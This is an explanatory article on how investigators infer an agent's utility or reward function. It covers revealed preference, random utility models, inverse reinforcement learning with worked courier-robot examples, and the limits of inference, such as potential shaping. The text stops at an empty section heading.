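# How to find out what an agent values: evidence from choices, counterfactual tests and change over time

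## What it means to say that an agent has a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent described by it prefers the outcome with the higher number. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy or how they will bet. Computer scientists use them to build artificial agents and to understand agents that others have built. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a shopper, a rat in a maze, a program that learns by trial and error, or a language model. Nobody can observe an agent's utility function directly, so investigators have to infer it from the agent's behaviour. They can sometimes change the agent's circumstances or check later whether its behaviour has changed.

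### From preferences to numbers

The starting point is preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats as a subjective comparative evaluation: agent A prefers X to Y. Preferences translate into a utility function only if they hang together in two ways. They have to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They also have to be transitive: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. (With infinitely many outcomes, a technical continuity condition comes on top.)

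Some agents don't meet the conditions for having a utility function. The encyclopedia gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps she holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. No utility function describes her, since u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) is impossible. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the economic theory of choice, notes that experiments have found systematic violations of these conditions in people. So there is a real possibility from the start that an agent has no utility function.

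The same chapter illustrates what the numbers mean when the conditions hold. Jill writes her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. She then numbers the rows any way she likes, as long as the numbers rise towards the top. If she prefers bread to a banana and a banana to an apple, she can number them 3, 2, 1 or 1000, 2, 1. Choices between outcomes that are certain therefore determine only the order of the utilities. The numbers don't show how strongly Jill prefers bread, and they don't measure pleasure or anything else she is trying to collect.

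The outcomes on the list have to include everything that matters to the agent. Most people have no general preference between coffee and beer, but they do have one at seven in the morning with cereal, and another on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. However, an investigator who can redescribe outcomes freely can fit a utility function to any behaviour. For example, someone's cyclic preferences over x, y and z are no longer cyclic if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two different outcomes. The claim that an agent has a utility function therefore has content only after the investigator has settled which outcomes count as the same.

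### What gambles add

An agent's preferences between gambles indicate how strongly it prefers one prize to another. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise has expected utility p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y). Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to derive a utility function from preferences over gambles. The main extra condition is independence, which means that if two gambles differ in a single prize, the agent prefers the gamble with the prize it prefers. An agent that meets this and the earlier conditions ranks gambles as if by expected utility.

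Marianne prefers bread to pineapple and pineapple to an apple. To measure her utilities, an investigator sets u(apple) = 0 and u(bread) = 1, an arbitrary choice of scale. The investigator then looks for the probability p at which she is indifferent between a pineapple for certain and a gamble that gives her bread with probability p and an apple otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, then u(pineapple) = 0.7.

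Only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes no preference, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no temperature. With a = 20 and b = 30, Marianne's utilities become 30, 44 and 50. The pineapple is still 70% of the way from the apple to the bread, as it is under every such rescaling. Squaring her original utilities gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which keeps the order but represents different preferences. A person with those utilities would choose the gamble, now worth 0.7, over the pineapple, worth 0.49.

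All this assumes that we know the agent's beliefs, and often we don't. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when he could have eloped with her. If we ignored his false belief, we would conclude that he prefers death to eloping with Juliet. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses the case to argue that choices reveal preferences only given premises about beliefs, and reveal beliefs only given premises about preferences. Ramsey found a way to infer both from choices among bets, though it needs a further assumption.

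### Behaviour over many steps

Most agents worth investigating act more than once. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation, including situations it has never faced. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows the whole policy, and so knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. Real investigators have only a finite record of the actions the agent happened to take.

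A reward function is a utility function for behaviour over many steps. It gives a number to each step, and the agent's total is

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Two agents with one reward function and different discount factors can behave quite differently, since the more impatient one will give up a large reward later for a small one soon. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy alone, and so do some less obvious changes, such as potential shaping, which adds bonuses and penalties that cancel out over a course of action.

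### Noisy choice and the courier robot

Perfect choosers are rare. A common way to allow for mistakes is to make the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × utility):

P(option i) = exp(β·uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·uⱼ)

Machine-learning researchers call this softmax or Boltzmann-rational choice. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the better one. With two options, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the difference in utility), so when β is above zero, the agent is less likely to choose the worse option when the difference is larger.

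Suppose a courier robot can carry parcels across a town by a fast route over cobbles, which shakes them, or by a slower route that doesn't. If the two routes differ in utility by 1 and β = ln 4 (about 1.39), the odds that the robot takes the route it prefers are exp(ln 4) = 4 to 1, so it takes that route on 80% of its runs. Doubling β would raise the odds to 16 to 1 and the share to about 94%.

Which of two routes a robot prefers, fast or careful, depends on its utility function. With a speed utility function, which assigns 1 to the fast route and 0 to the careful one, the robot takes the fast route on 80% of runs. With a care utility function, which reverses those values, it takes the fast route on 20% of runs.

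Under this rule, the frequencies depend only on the product of β and the utility difference, so a robot with a difference of 2 and half the β also splits its runs 80 to 20. When outcomes are certain, a perfect agent's choices reveal only how it ranks them, but a noisy agent's choice frequencies also show how large one utility gap is compared with another. This holds only if the rule correctly describes the agent's mistakes. A robot with a wrong map makes the same mistake every time, and an investigator using the rule will misread that mistake as a preference.

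### Two readings of the claim

Suppose an investigator concludes that the courier has the care utility function. She might mean either of two things.

On the descriptive reading, she is offering a compact description that predicts the robot's behaviour. The best-known version of this reading is the intentional stance, a strategy the philosopher Dennett set out in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires. He himself raised the objection that the lectern in his lecture room would then have them too, since it behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised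 world and wants above all to stay there. He answered that the stance adds no predictive power in the lectern's case, because everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing.

Ten years later, Dennett (1991) gave a sharper test in *Real Patterns*. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form bars with a few stray specks, a description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is much shorter. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The courier's route choices pass this test by a modest margin, since a plain list of 1,000 choices takes 1,000 bits and an ideal code that exploits the 80–20 split needs about 722. But "careful four times in five" achieves the same saving without mentioning utility.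 Utilities add something only when the same few numbers also predict choices outside the record, such as what the robot does when a third route opens.

On the mechanistic reading, saying that a robot has a utility function is a claim about what inside it produces its behaviour. Suppose one courier robot computes a score for each route and applies the noisy choice rule to the scores, while another contains a single instruction to take the careful route with probability 0.8. Their records look alike, but only the first robot contains anything that could properly be called a utility function. Dennett distinguished this kind of claim from a claim about behaviour. He thought it beyond doubt that human behaviour shows the pattern, and thought the case for a matching pattern in the brain reasonable but far from overwhelming.

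Economists have had a similar argument. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice, without reference to mental states. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* holds that preferences are subjective states which, together with beliefs, cause choices, and that economists cannot do without them. To predict whether Darcy will propose to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, one needs to know whether he prefers that she accept or refuse, which is never his choice to make. This is a good objection to Samuelson but a weaker one to Dennett, whose descriptions may mention wants that no single choice displays, as long as they help with prediction.

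The descriptive reading has a different weakness, because on its own it is too easy to satisfy. McGregor and colleagues proved, in a framework where an agent tries to make some success event happen at least once, that every system can be interpreted as optimally pursuing at least one goal. This interpretation may be trivial, since every policy is optimal if success comes whatever the system does. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which works from external behaviour alone, adds that a given system generally has many such interpretations. Saying that some utility function fits an agent therefore tells us almost nothing about the agent. The important questions are how simple the function is and how far its predictions extend. Researchers have tried to turn such considerations into formal measures of goal-directedness, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness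 in AI Systems* (2024) reviews some of these measures.

Different tests give evidence about different readings. Fitting a utility function to recorded choices, or checking whether a language model's choices are consistent with one another, tests the description. Changing what an action leads to is a stronger test, because the description must then hold in conditions that weren't used to build it. That test also gives some indirect evidence about mechanism, since the courier with the single instruction will keep taking the careful route after it stops sparing the parcels. Direct evidence for the mechanistic reading requires altering the part of the agent that supposedly holds the utilities and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. A shift in behaviour over time bears only on the description until someone finds out what changed in the agent.

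### Three kinds of evidence

Choices are usually the easiest evidence to collect. The courier robot's log lists the route, load and weather for each run. But it covers only the situations that arose, and it doesn't record what the robot believed.

An investigator can also ask how the agent would behave if its circumstances or utilities were different. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses this idea to test intention: if an agent changes its behaviour when an outcome is guaranteed in advance, it was acting for the sake of that outcome. Suppose someone packs the courier's parcels in foam so that they arrive intact by either route. If the robot was taking the longer route to protect them and knows about the foam, it no longer has that reason to take the longer route.

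The remaining evidence is change over time. If the courier went fast all winter and goes carefully in spring, its utilities may have changed, or it may have learned in March how rough the cobbles are. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives a human example, in which Margaret likes strawberry ice cream until she reads that it has caused an outbreak of *E. coli*. We can describe her as having a new preference, or the old preference and new information about the ice cream.

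The computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions separates a weaker and a stronger kind of question about what would happen under other conditions. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) labels the hierarchy's levels observing, acting and imagining, and the two kinds of question belong to the last two. Observing the courier through its log shows that it tends to go carefully when it carries glass, perhaps because glass orders come in the evening, when the fast route is jammed. Acting, or intervening, means changing one part of the situation while the rest works as before, here by assigning the glass to runs at random. Observational data alone cannot answer an interventional question, as *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) stresses. Imagining concerns a particular case that has already happened. For example, if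 the robot carried glass on Tuesday and went carefully, would it have gone fast on that same run with a crate of books?

Even perfect experiments can leave a question of this last sort open. Suppose an engineer can reverse the courier's utilities, and the courier goes carefully on 80% of runs with the original utilities and on 20% with the reversed ones. Out of 100 runs with the original utilities, 80 were careful. The frequencies allow any number from 60 to 80 of those careful runs to have been fast if the engineer had reversed the utilities beforehand. If a single random number between 0 and 1 settles each run, and the courier goes carefully when that number is below 0.8 with the original utilities or below 0.2 with the reversed ones, the answer is 60. If reversing the utilities also brings a fresh random number, the answer is 64 on average. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*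 (2025) gives the general rule that a counterfactual answer requires a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the underlying mechanisms. Knowing how the courier generates its random numbers would therefore narrow the range, while observing more runs would not.

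## Inferring a utility function from observed choices

An investigator can learn about an agent's utilities from its choices alone if she assumes something about how it turns utilities into choices. Revealed preference, the oldest method, assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that its utilities stay the same. Random utility models allow for apparent mistakes but require an assumption about how those mistakes are distributed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour over many steps, so it also requires a model of what the agent's actions lead to.

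### Revealed preference

Samuelson's idea was that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she likes the one she bought at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she must like her own strictly more, since she could have bought the other and spent the change on something extra. Each purchase therefore lets us compare the basket she bought with every other basket she could have afforded at that week's prices.

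The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires these comparisons to be consistent. It rules out chains of comparisons that lead from a basket back to itself and include at least one strict preference, which *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) calls revealed preference cycles. The stamp collector's swaps formed such a cycle.

Suppose Anna and Ben each spend 10 euros a week on bread and apples. In week 1 a loaf costs 1 euro and an apple 2 euros. In week 2 the prices are swapped.

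| Shopper and week | Basket bought | Amount spent | Cost of the shopper's other basket at the same prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, week 1 | 6 loaves, 2 apples | 10 | 8 |
| Anna, week 2 | 4 loaves, 2 apples | 10 | 14 |
| Ben, week 1 | 2 loaves, 4 apples | 10 | 8 |
| Ben, week 2 | 4 loaves, 2 apples | 10 | 8 |

Anna passes the test. In week 1 she could have afforded her week 2 basket but didn't buy it, so she prefers the week 1 basket. Her choice in week 2 is consistent with that preference because she could no longer afford the week 1 basket. Ben fails because in each week he turned down the other week's basket although it was cheaper, so he would have to prefer each basket to the other.

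Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's purchases pass this test, some utility function explains them. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the theorem as three equivalent statements: (1) the purchases satisfy GARP; (2) they are explained by a utility function under which the shopper can always be made slightly better off; and (3) they are explained by a continuous, strictly increasing utility function with non-increasing returns. Without the condition that she can always be made better off, a function that gives every basket the same number would explain any purchases. The theorem also implies that no finite list of purchases of this kind can refute non-increasing returns on its own, because any list explained by a utility function that meets this condition is also explained by one with non-increasing returns.

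The proof comes with a recipe. The investigator looks for a utility uₜ for each week's basket, and a positive number λₜ for the value of an extra euro that week, such that for every pair of weeks s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − amount spent in week t)

For Anna, with both λs set to 1 and u₂ set to 0, any u₁ from 2 to 4 satisfies the inequalities. For Ben, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, which cannot both hold when the λs are positive.

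As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, many utility functions can fit the same finite data. If u₁ = 2, the recipe gives Anna a utility equal to the smaller of (loaves + 2 × apples − 8) and (2 × loaves + apples − 10). If u₁ = 4, the 8 becomes a 6. Both functions fit all her purchases, but the first ranks 3 loaves and 4 apples above 5 loaves and 1 apple, and the second ranks them the other way.

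Real shoppers' choices are often slightly inconsistent, and Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how inconsistent they are. A comparison counts only if the rejected basket cost less than a certain fraction of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest fraction at which no contradictions remain. Ben scores 0.8, as if he wasted up to a fifth of his money. A consistent shopper scores 1, but according to *Revealed Rationality*, an inconsistent shopper can also score 1 when a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

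Anna's pass is only weak evidence that she has a utility function, because a shopper choosing at random would probably pass too. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the practice of comparing real shoppers with random ones to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random on their budget lines. With these two budgets, and fractions of a loaf allowed, a random shopper passes 8 times in 9, while a utility maximiser always passes. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is therefore only 9/8 in favour of Anna's having a utility function. More weeks, with budgets that overlap more, would make the test harder to pass by luck.

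Economists have mostly used these tests to check whether choices are consistent. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) study how to find the agent's actual utility function. They show that even when the full set of preferences would determine the function, an investigator can fit ever larger sets of choices with a series of functions that never approaches the right one. For choices among uncertain money payments, however, they show that an experiment that recovers the agent's preferences also recovers its utility function under a broad class of standard theories, provided the agent always prefers an option that pays more whatever happens. The agent may make mistakes, as long as its probability of choosing the option it prefers exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

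### Random utility

Ben may have had guests in week 1 who wanted apples. Random utility models, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, treat such things as part of the agent's utility that the investigator can't see. Each option has a total utility vᵢ + εᵢ, where vᵢ is the part she can calculate and εᵢ is the rest. The agent picks the option with the highest total. If the hidden parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities follow the noisy choice rule, with β absorbed into the utilities. This is the logit model, and the agent in it makes no mistakes. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that each driver takes the best route by his own standards, and that his choices look random because the observer doesn't see everything that matters to him.

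To estimate the model, the investigator writes v as a weighted sum of features and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For example, suppose a courier robot can take a fast route or a careful one that is 10 minutes longer but spares the parcels 30 jolts, and it chooses the careful route on 80% of runs. When roadworks increase the difference to 20 minutes, the share drops to 50%. The log-odds of choosing the careful route fall from ln 4 to 0, so the ten extra minutes lower them by ln 4, or about 0.14 per minute. In the second case, 20 minutes exactly offset 30 jolts, so the robot will accept 40 seconds of delay to avoid one jolt. Both cases are needed because one log-odds figure can't determine two weights.

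Assuming that the hidden parts are independent leads to wrong predictions when options resemble each other. In McFadden's example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The logit model keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1, so it predicts one third for each option, but the commuter still drives half the time and splits the bus trips between the two colours. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) points out that an observer who relied on the logit model and saw the commuter drive would infer a stronger liking for driving just because there were two buses. The probit model avoids this error by using normal distributions for the hidden parts and letting them be correlated, but it has no simple formula and usually requires simulation.

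### Inverse reinforcement learning

A robot that drives to a charger may value charging itself, or only the deliveries that a full battery makes possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* addresses this ambiguity by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the basic case, the investigator knows the policy, the discount factor and the probability that each action leads to each next situation.

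To test a candidate reward function, an observer first calculates the value of every situation, meaning the discounted reward that the agent would collect from there by following the observed policy. The observer then checks every alternative action in every situation. The candidate passes if no alternative leads, on average, to a next situation of higher value than the policy's action does. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this test from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation is its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. If rewards depend only on where the agent is, its action doesn't affect the current reward, so only the next situation matters.

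Suppose a robot can be at the charger or at the shop, can stay or move at each step, and always ends up staying at the shop. If the shop gives reward 1, the charger gives 0, and γ = 0.9, being at the shop is worth 10 and being at the charger is worth 9, so this reward function is consistent with the robot's behaviour. So is every other reward function that gives the shop at least as much reward as the charger, including the one that gives both of them nothing. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed actions were worth much more than the next-best ones, and penalised large rewards.

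Maximum-entropy IRL settles the choice differently, and it no longer needs the agent to be perfect. The investigator lists features that might matter, such as minutes and jolts, and averages them over the recorded behaviour. Of all the probability distributions over routes that have the same averages, she takes the most random one, because a less random distribution would build in something she has no evidence for. The result always has the form

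P(route) ∝ exp(w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …)

and the weights w define the reward function.

Suppose the courier has three routes, with 0, 10 and 20 jolts, and in 70 runs it collects 400 jolts, or about 5.7 per run. The algorithm starts with a weight of zero on jolts, which makes all three routes equally likely and gives an expected 10 jolts per run. That is more than the observed average, so it makes the weight negative, recalculates and repeats until the two averages agree. It stops at about −0.07 per jolt. At that weight, every ten extra jolts halve a route's probability, so the algorithm predicts 40 runs on the smoothest route, 20 on the middle one and 10 on the roughest. Now suppose the courier actually took those routes 50, 0 and 20 times. That also makes 400 jolts, so the algorithm returns the same weight. The investigator will notice the error only if she compares the predicted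 routes with the real ones, and she would then know that the courier responds to something besides jolts.

A city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to calculate the probability of each turn, then forwards to calculate how often the agent would use each street. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model of this kind on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, route to a known destination, and destination from the first part of a trip. Hussain's *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the method a route match of 78.79%, against 72.38% for a model based on travel time alone. The gain from inferring other preferences is modest because travel time already predicts most of the drivers' route choices.

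Both of these methods end with a single reward function. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007, gives a probability for every candidate. The investigator starts with a prior, which says how plausible she finds each reward function before she sees any behaviour. The noisy choice rule gives the likelihood, the probability of the recorded actions if that reward function were the agent's. For behaviour over many steps, the utility of an action in the rule is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking it. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives the posterior:

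P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

### The courier's ten runs

Suppose the courier takes the fast route on 8 runs out of 10. With the speed utility function it takes that route with probability 0.8 on each run, and with the care utility function with probability 0.2. Each fast run is therefore four times as probable under speed, and each careful run is four times as probable under care. Two of the fast runs cancel the two careful ones, which leaves six:

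(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) = (0.8/0.2)⁶ = 4⁶ = 4,096

If the investigator initially thought speed and care equally likely, she should now be 99.98% confident that the robot values speed. If she had thought care a thousand times more likely, perhaps because the manufacturer advertises gentle handling, the odds for speed would now be only about 4 to 1.

This is a very large number to get out of ten choices, and it depends on assumptions that the log can't check. Changing any one of four of them makes a big difference:

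| Assumed | Changed to | Likelihood ratio in favour of speed |
|---|---|---|
| β = ln 4 with a utility gap of 1, so the robot takes its preferred route on 80% of runs | β = ln 2, so it does so on 67% of runs | 64 |
| The robot knows which route is which | A 1% chance that its map has the two routes swapped throughout | 97 |
| Every run is a separate decision | One decision a day: fast for all 8 runs on Monday, careful for both runs on Tuesday | 1 |
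| The rival hypothesis is that the robot values care | The rival is that it has no preference and picks at random | 7 |

The swapped map is the most instructive of these. A robot that values care but has the wrong map takes the fast route 80% of the time, thinking it is the smooth one. Once the investigator allows even a 1% chance of that, more data will never push the ratio much above 99, because a robot that values speed and has the right map would behave the same way. The last row shows that the ratio of 4,096 measures only how badly the care hypothesis fits the data, and ten runs are weak evidence that the robot has any preference.

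The calculation also assumes that both routes were open on every run, that load and weather did not affect the utilities, and that the log includes careful runs as reliably as fast ones. It assumes that β is the same under both hypotheses and that the robot's errors favour neither route, which would be false if a steering fault pulled it towards the cobbles. Finally, it assumes that the robot did not change or learn anything relevant during the ten runs, and did not choose its routes to influence the investigator.

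Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), address the same weakness in inferences about people, who have false beliefs, plan badly and give in to temptations they had meant to resist. They include these failings in the model of how a person decides and infer them together with the preferences. This corrects only for failings the investigator has thought of.

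### How people infer each other's preferences

People often infer what others like from what they choose. Jern and colleagues tested whether people do this by working backwards from the choice, using a model of how others decide. They gave 85 students a set of cards, each showing a choice made by a hypothetical person. For one group, the options were bags of sweets. The students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. The strongest evidence was choosing X alone over four other single sweets. Choosing a bag with X and three more sweets over a bag with one sweet was weak evidence, because nearly anyone would do that.

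The model added up the utilities of the sweets in each bag, applied the logit formula and used Bayes' rule to infer the utility of X. In a simplified example from the paper, every sweet has utility 1 with probability 0.6 and utility 2 with probability 0.4. After someone picks X over A and B, the probability that X has utility 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.56. If X is in every bag, that probability stays at 0.40.

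The model had no parameters fitted to the students' answers, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with their average ranking. For a second group, who judged how well people tolerated a particular electric shock, the correlation was 0.90. When the researchers ranked the choices only by how probable each would be for someone who liked X best, the correlation for sweets was −0.51. A choice that fits a preference for X is no evidence of that preference if everybody else would make the same choice. The model fitted individuals in the shock group less well. For 21 of the 39 participants analysed, a rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks accepted, did at least as well as the model.

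In another experiment, the researchers repeated and extended a 1974 study by Darren Newtson with 160 people online. Newtson had used two rules of thumb. A choice is better evidence of a liking for X if the chosen option has fewer other attractions, and if the rejected options have more. The rules conflict when Lee takes a bag with X and A over two other bags of two sweets, while Rachel takes X alone over two single sweets. Newtson's participants had judged that the equivalent of Rachel had the stronger preference for X, which his rules couldn't explain. The new participants and the model both gave the same answer. If X is Rachel's favourite, she can't value either of the other sweets more, but even if X is Lee's favourite, Lee may value a different pair more.

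A further experiment tested whether observers expect others to choose perfectly. If they did, seeing someone repeat a choice would tell them nothing new. The 30 participants treated repetition as extra evidence, and in all eight comparisons a model of a noisy chooser fitted their judgments better than a model of a perfect one. This may depend on the setting, since Jern and colleagues doubt that anyone would expect a person to choose at random between $10 and $20.

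Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found in *The Child as Econometrician* that a similar model from econometrics matches the inferences young children make. The experiments support inverse decision-making as an account of how observers reason, but they provide little evidence about how often observers are right, because the people on the cards were invented and had no real preferences to check the answers against.

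People also infer preferences from how long a choice takes. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) note that a choice shows the direction of a preference but little of its strength, whereas a quick decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests hesitation. Their participants could infer preferences from speed alone. An investigator who has only a few choices per agent should therefore record how long each one took, provided that decision time also reflects strength of preference in that agent.

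### Rewards from comparisons and rewards as code

Developers of language models now routinely use a form of IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a decision process in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward function is missing. Developers supply one by showing people pairs of answers and fitting a reward function to their preferences. The result is an estimate of those people's utility function. It is evidence of what the language model values after training only to the extent that the training worked.

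The fitted reward also depends on what the investigator assumes those people are comparing. Most methods assume that they compare the total reward in two stretches of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions, and this predicted real people's preferences better in a simple driving game. They also proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, an investigator can find a reward function with the same best policies as the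 true one, which the usual assumption doesn't guarantee.

Most recent IRL methods represent the reward function as a neural network, which is hard to read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Apple that produces a short computer program instead. A language model receives examples of expert behaviour and writes several candidate programs, each of which assigns a number to any situation. The method scores the candidates by how well they distinguish situations in expert runs from those in other runs, such as random ones. It then gives the language model a good candidate and the situations that candidate got wrong, prompts it for an improved version, keeps the best programs and repeats. In some experiments, the researchers also trained a new agent on the best program and added that agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples.

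GRACE was tested on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent has to fetch objects or open doors. Eight expert runs per task were enough for GRACE to write reward programs that scored every expert situation above every other one in the test data. A more demanding check is to train a fresh agent on the recovered reward and see whether it does the task. On a task with two doors, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded every time, as did agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, an older imitation method, reached 37% with 2,000 expert runs. In a test that combined many tasks, the success rates were 92% for GRACE, 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. But a program that sorts all the recorded situations correctly can still be a poor substitute for the true reward. On a new task in which the agent had to open a matching door, the success rate was 35% with GRACE's reward and 79%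 with the true reward.

On simulated walking robots, GRACE came close to the true reward for some bodies, but GAIL with 200 expert runs beat it on the humanoid, the most complicated body. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles long lists of numbers poorly, and they name large inputs such as images as the method's main limitation.

The advantage of a program is that an investigator can read it and see whether it rewards reaching the ball or merely standing near a wall where the ball happened to be. The program is still a hypothesis about the agent, written by a language model trained on many human-designed tasks. That training works much like a Bayesian prior over plausible goals, which probably explains why eight examples were enough. The same prior could mislead an investigator if the agent has a goal no human designer would have thought of, and the BabyAI tasks, which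 involve balls, boxes and doors, don't test for that.

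## What choices cannot settle

An investigator can't determine some facts about an agent's utility function from its choices, however many she records. Some of these gaps are harmless. For example, multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change what the agent chooses. But other gaps can lead her to conclude that the agent wants the opposite of what it wants. To close those, she needs a different kind of data or an assumption that the choices can't confirm.

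### Every record fits some utility function

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so a useful one must also be simpler than the record of that behaviour and predict choices outside it. However erratic a courier robot's log is, an investigator can fit it with a function that assigns 1 to the history in the log and 0 to every other history. But that function takes about as long to write down as the log and predicts nothing about the next run.

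Even an orderly agent can fail this test. Suppose a clerk never lies, even when one lie would stop her colleagues from telling five. Her rule is short, but a utility function for her has to single out her own lie at this moment and ignore the other five, so it only restates the rule in numbers. By contrast, a commuter who finds her usual bridge closed looks for another way to work. We can predict this if we know that she wants to get to work, but not if we know only that she turns left at the bridge.

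### Potential shaping

Two short reward functions can also fit the same behaviour equally well. One way to construct such a pair is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the definition. Assign any number Φ(s), a potential, to every situation s, and change the reward for each step from s to the next situation s′:

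new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step the agent gains the (discounted) potential of the situation it enters and gives back the potential of the one it leaves.

For example, suppose an agent at A can go to B for a reward of 0 and then to the goal for a reward of 10, or straight to the goal for a reward of 3. Suppose also that γ is 1, B has a potential of 4, and A and the goal each have a potential of 0.

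| Step | Old reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | + 4 − 0 | 4 |
| B to the goal | 10 | + 0 − 4 | 6 |
| A to the goal | 3 | + 0 − 0 | 3 |

With either set of rewards, the road through B is worth 10 and the direct road is worth 3. Therefore, no record of an agent's trips from A to the goal can show which set the agent has, even if it chooses noisily.

Over a whole course of action, the intermediate potentials cancel, so after T steps shaping has added only γᵀ·Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). The first situation is the same for all the options the agent is comparing. The last situation makes no difference if every episode ends at the goal, or if behaviour goes on forever and discounting shrinks its term to zero.

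The new rewards can change what the agent does if an episode can end at B. Stopping there is worth 0 with the old rewards and 4 with the new ones, while the direct road is worth 3 with either. If someone closes the road from B to the goal, an agent with the old rewards goes straight to the goal, and an agent with the new ones goes to B and stays there. Both agents would take the direct road if the new rewards also included −4 for stopping at B, which cancels the potential. An investigator who treats two reward functions as equivalent should therefore specify where episodes can end.

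Two other differences between reward functions don't affect how they rank policies. The first is scale, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The second is how reward is spread across an action's possible results, because only the average matters. For example, an action that leads to a reward of 2 half the time and to nothing otherwise has the same effect on choice as one that always brings 1. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and changes that preserve each action's average reward. If the agent follows the noisy choice rule and the investigator knows β, she can also determine the scale.

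### Watching the agent in more than one environment

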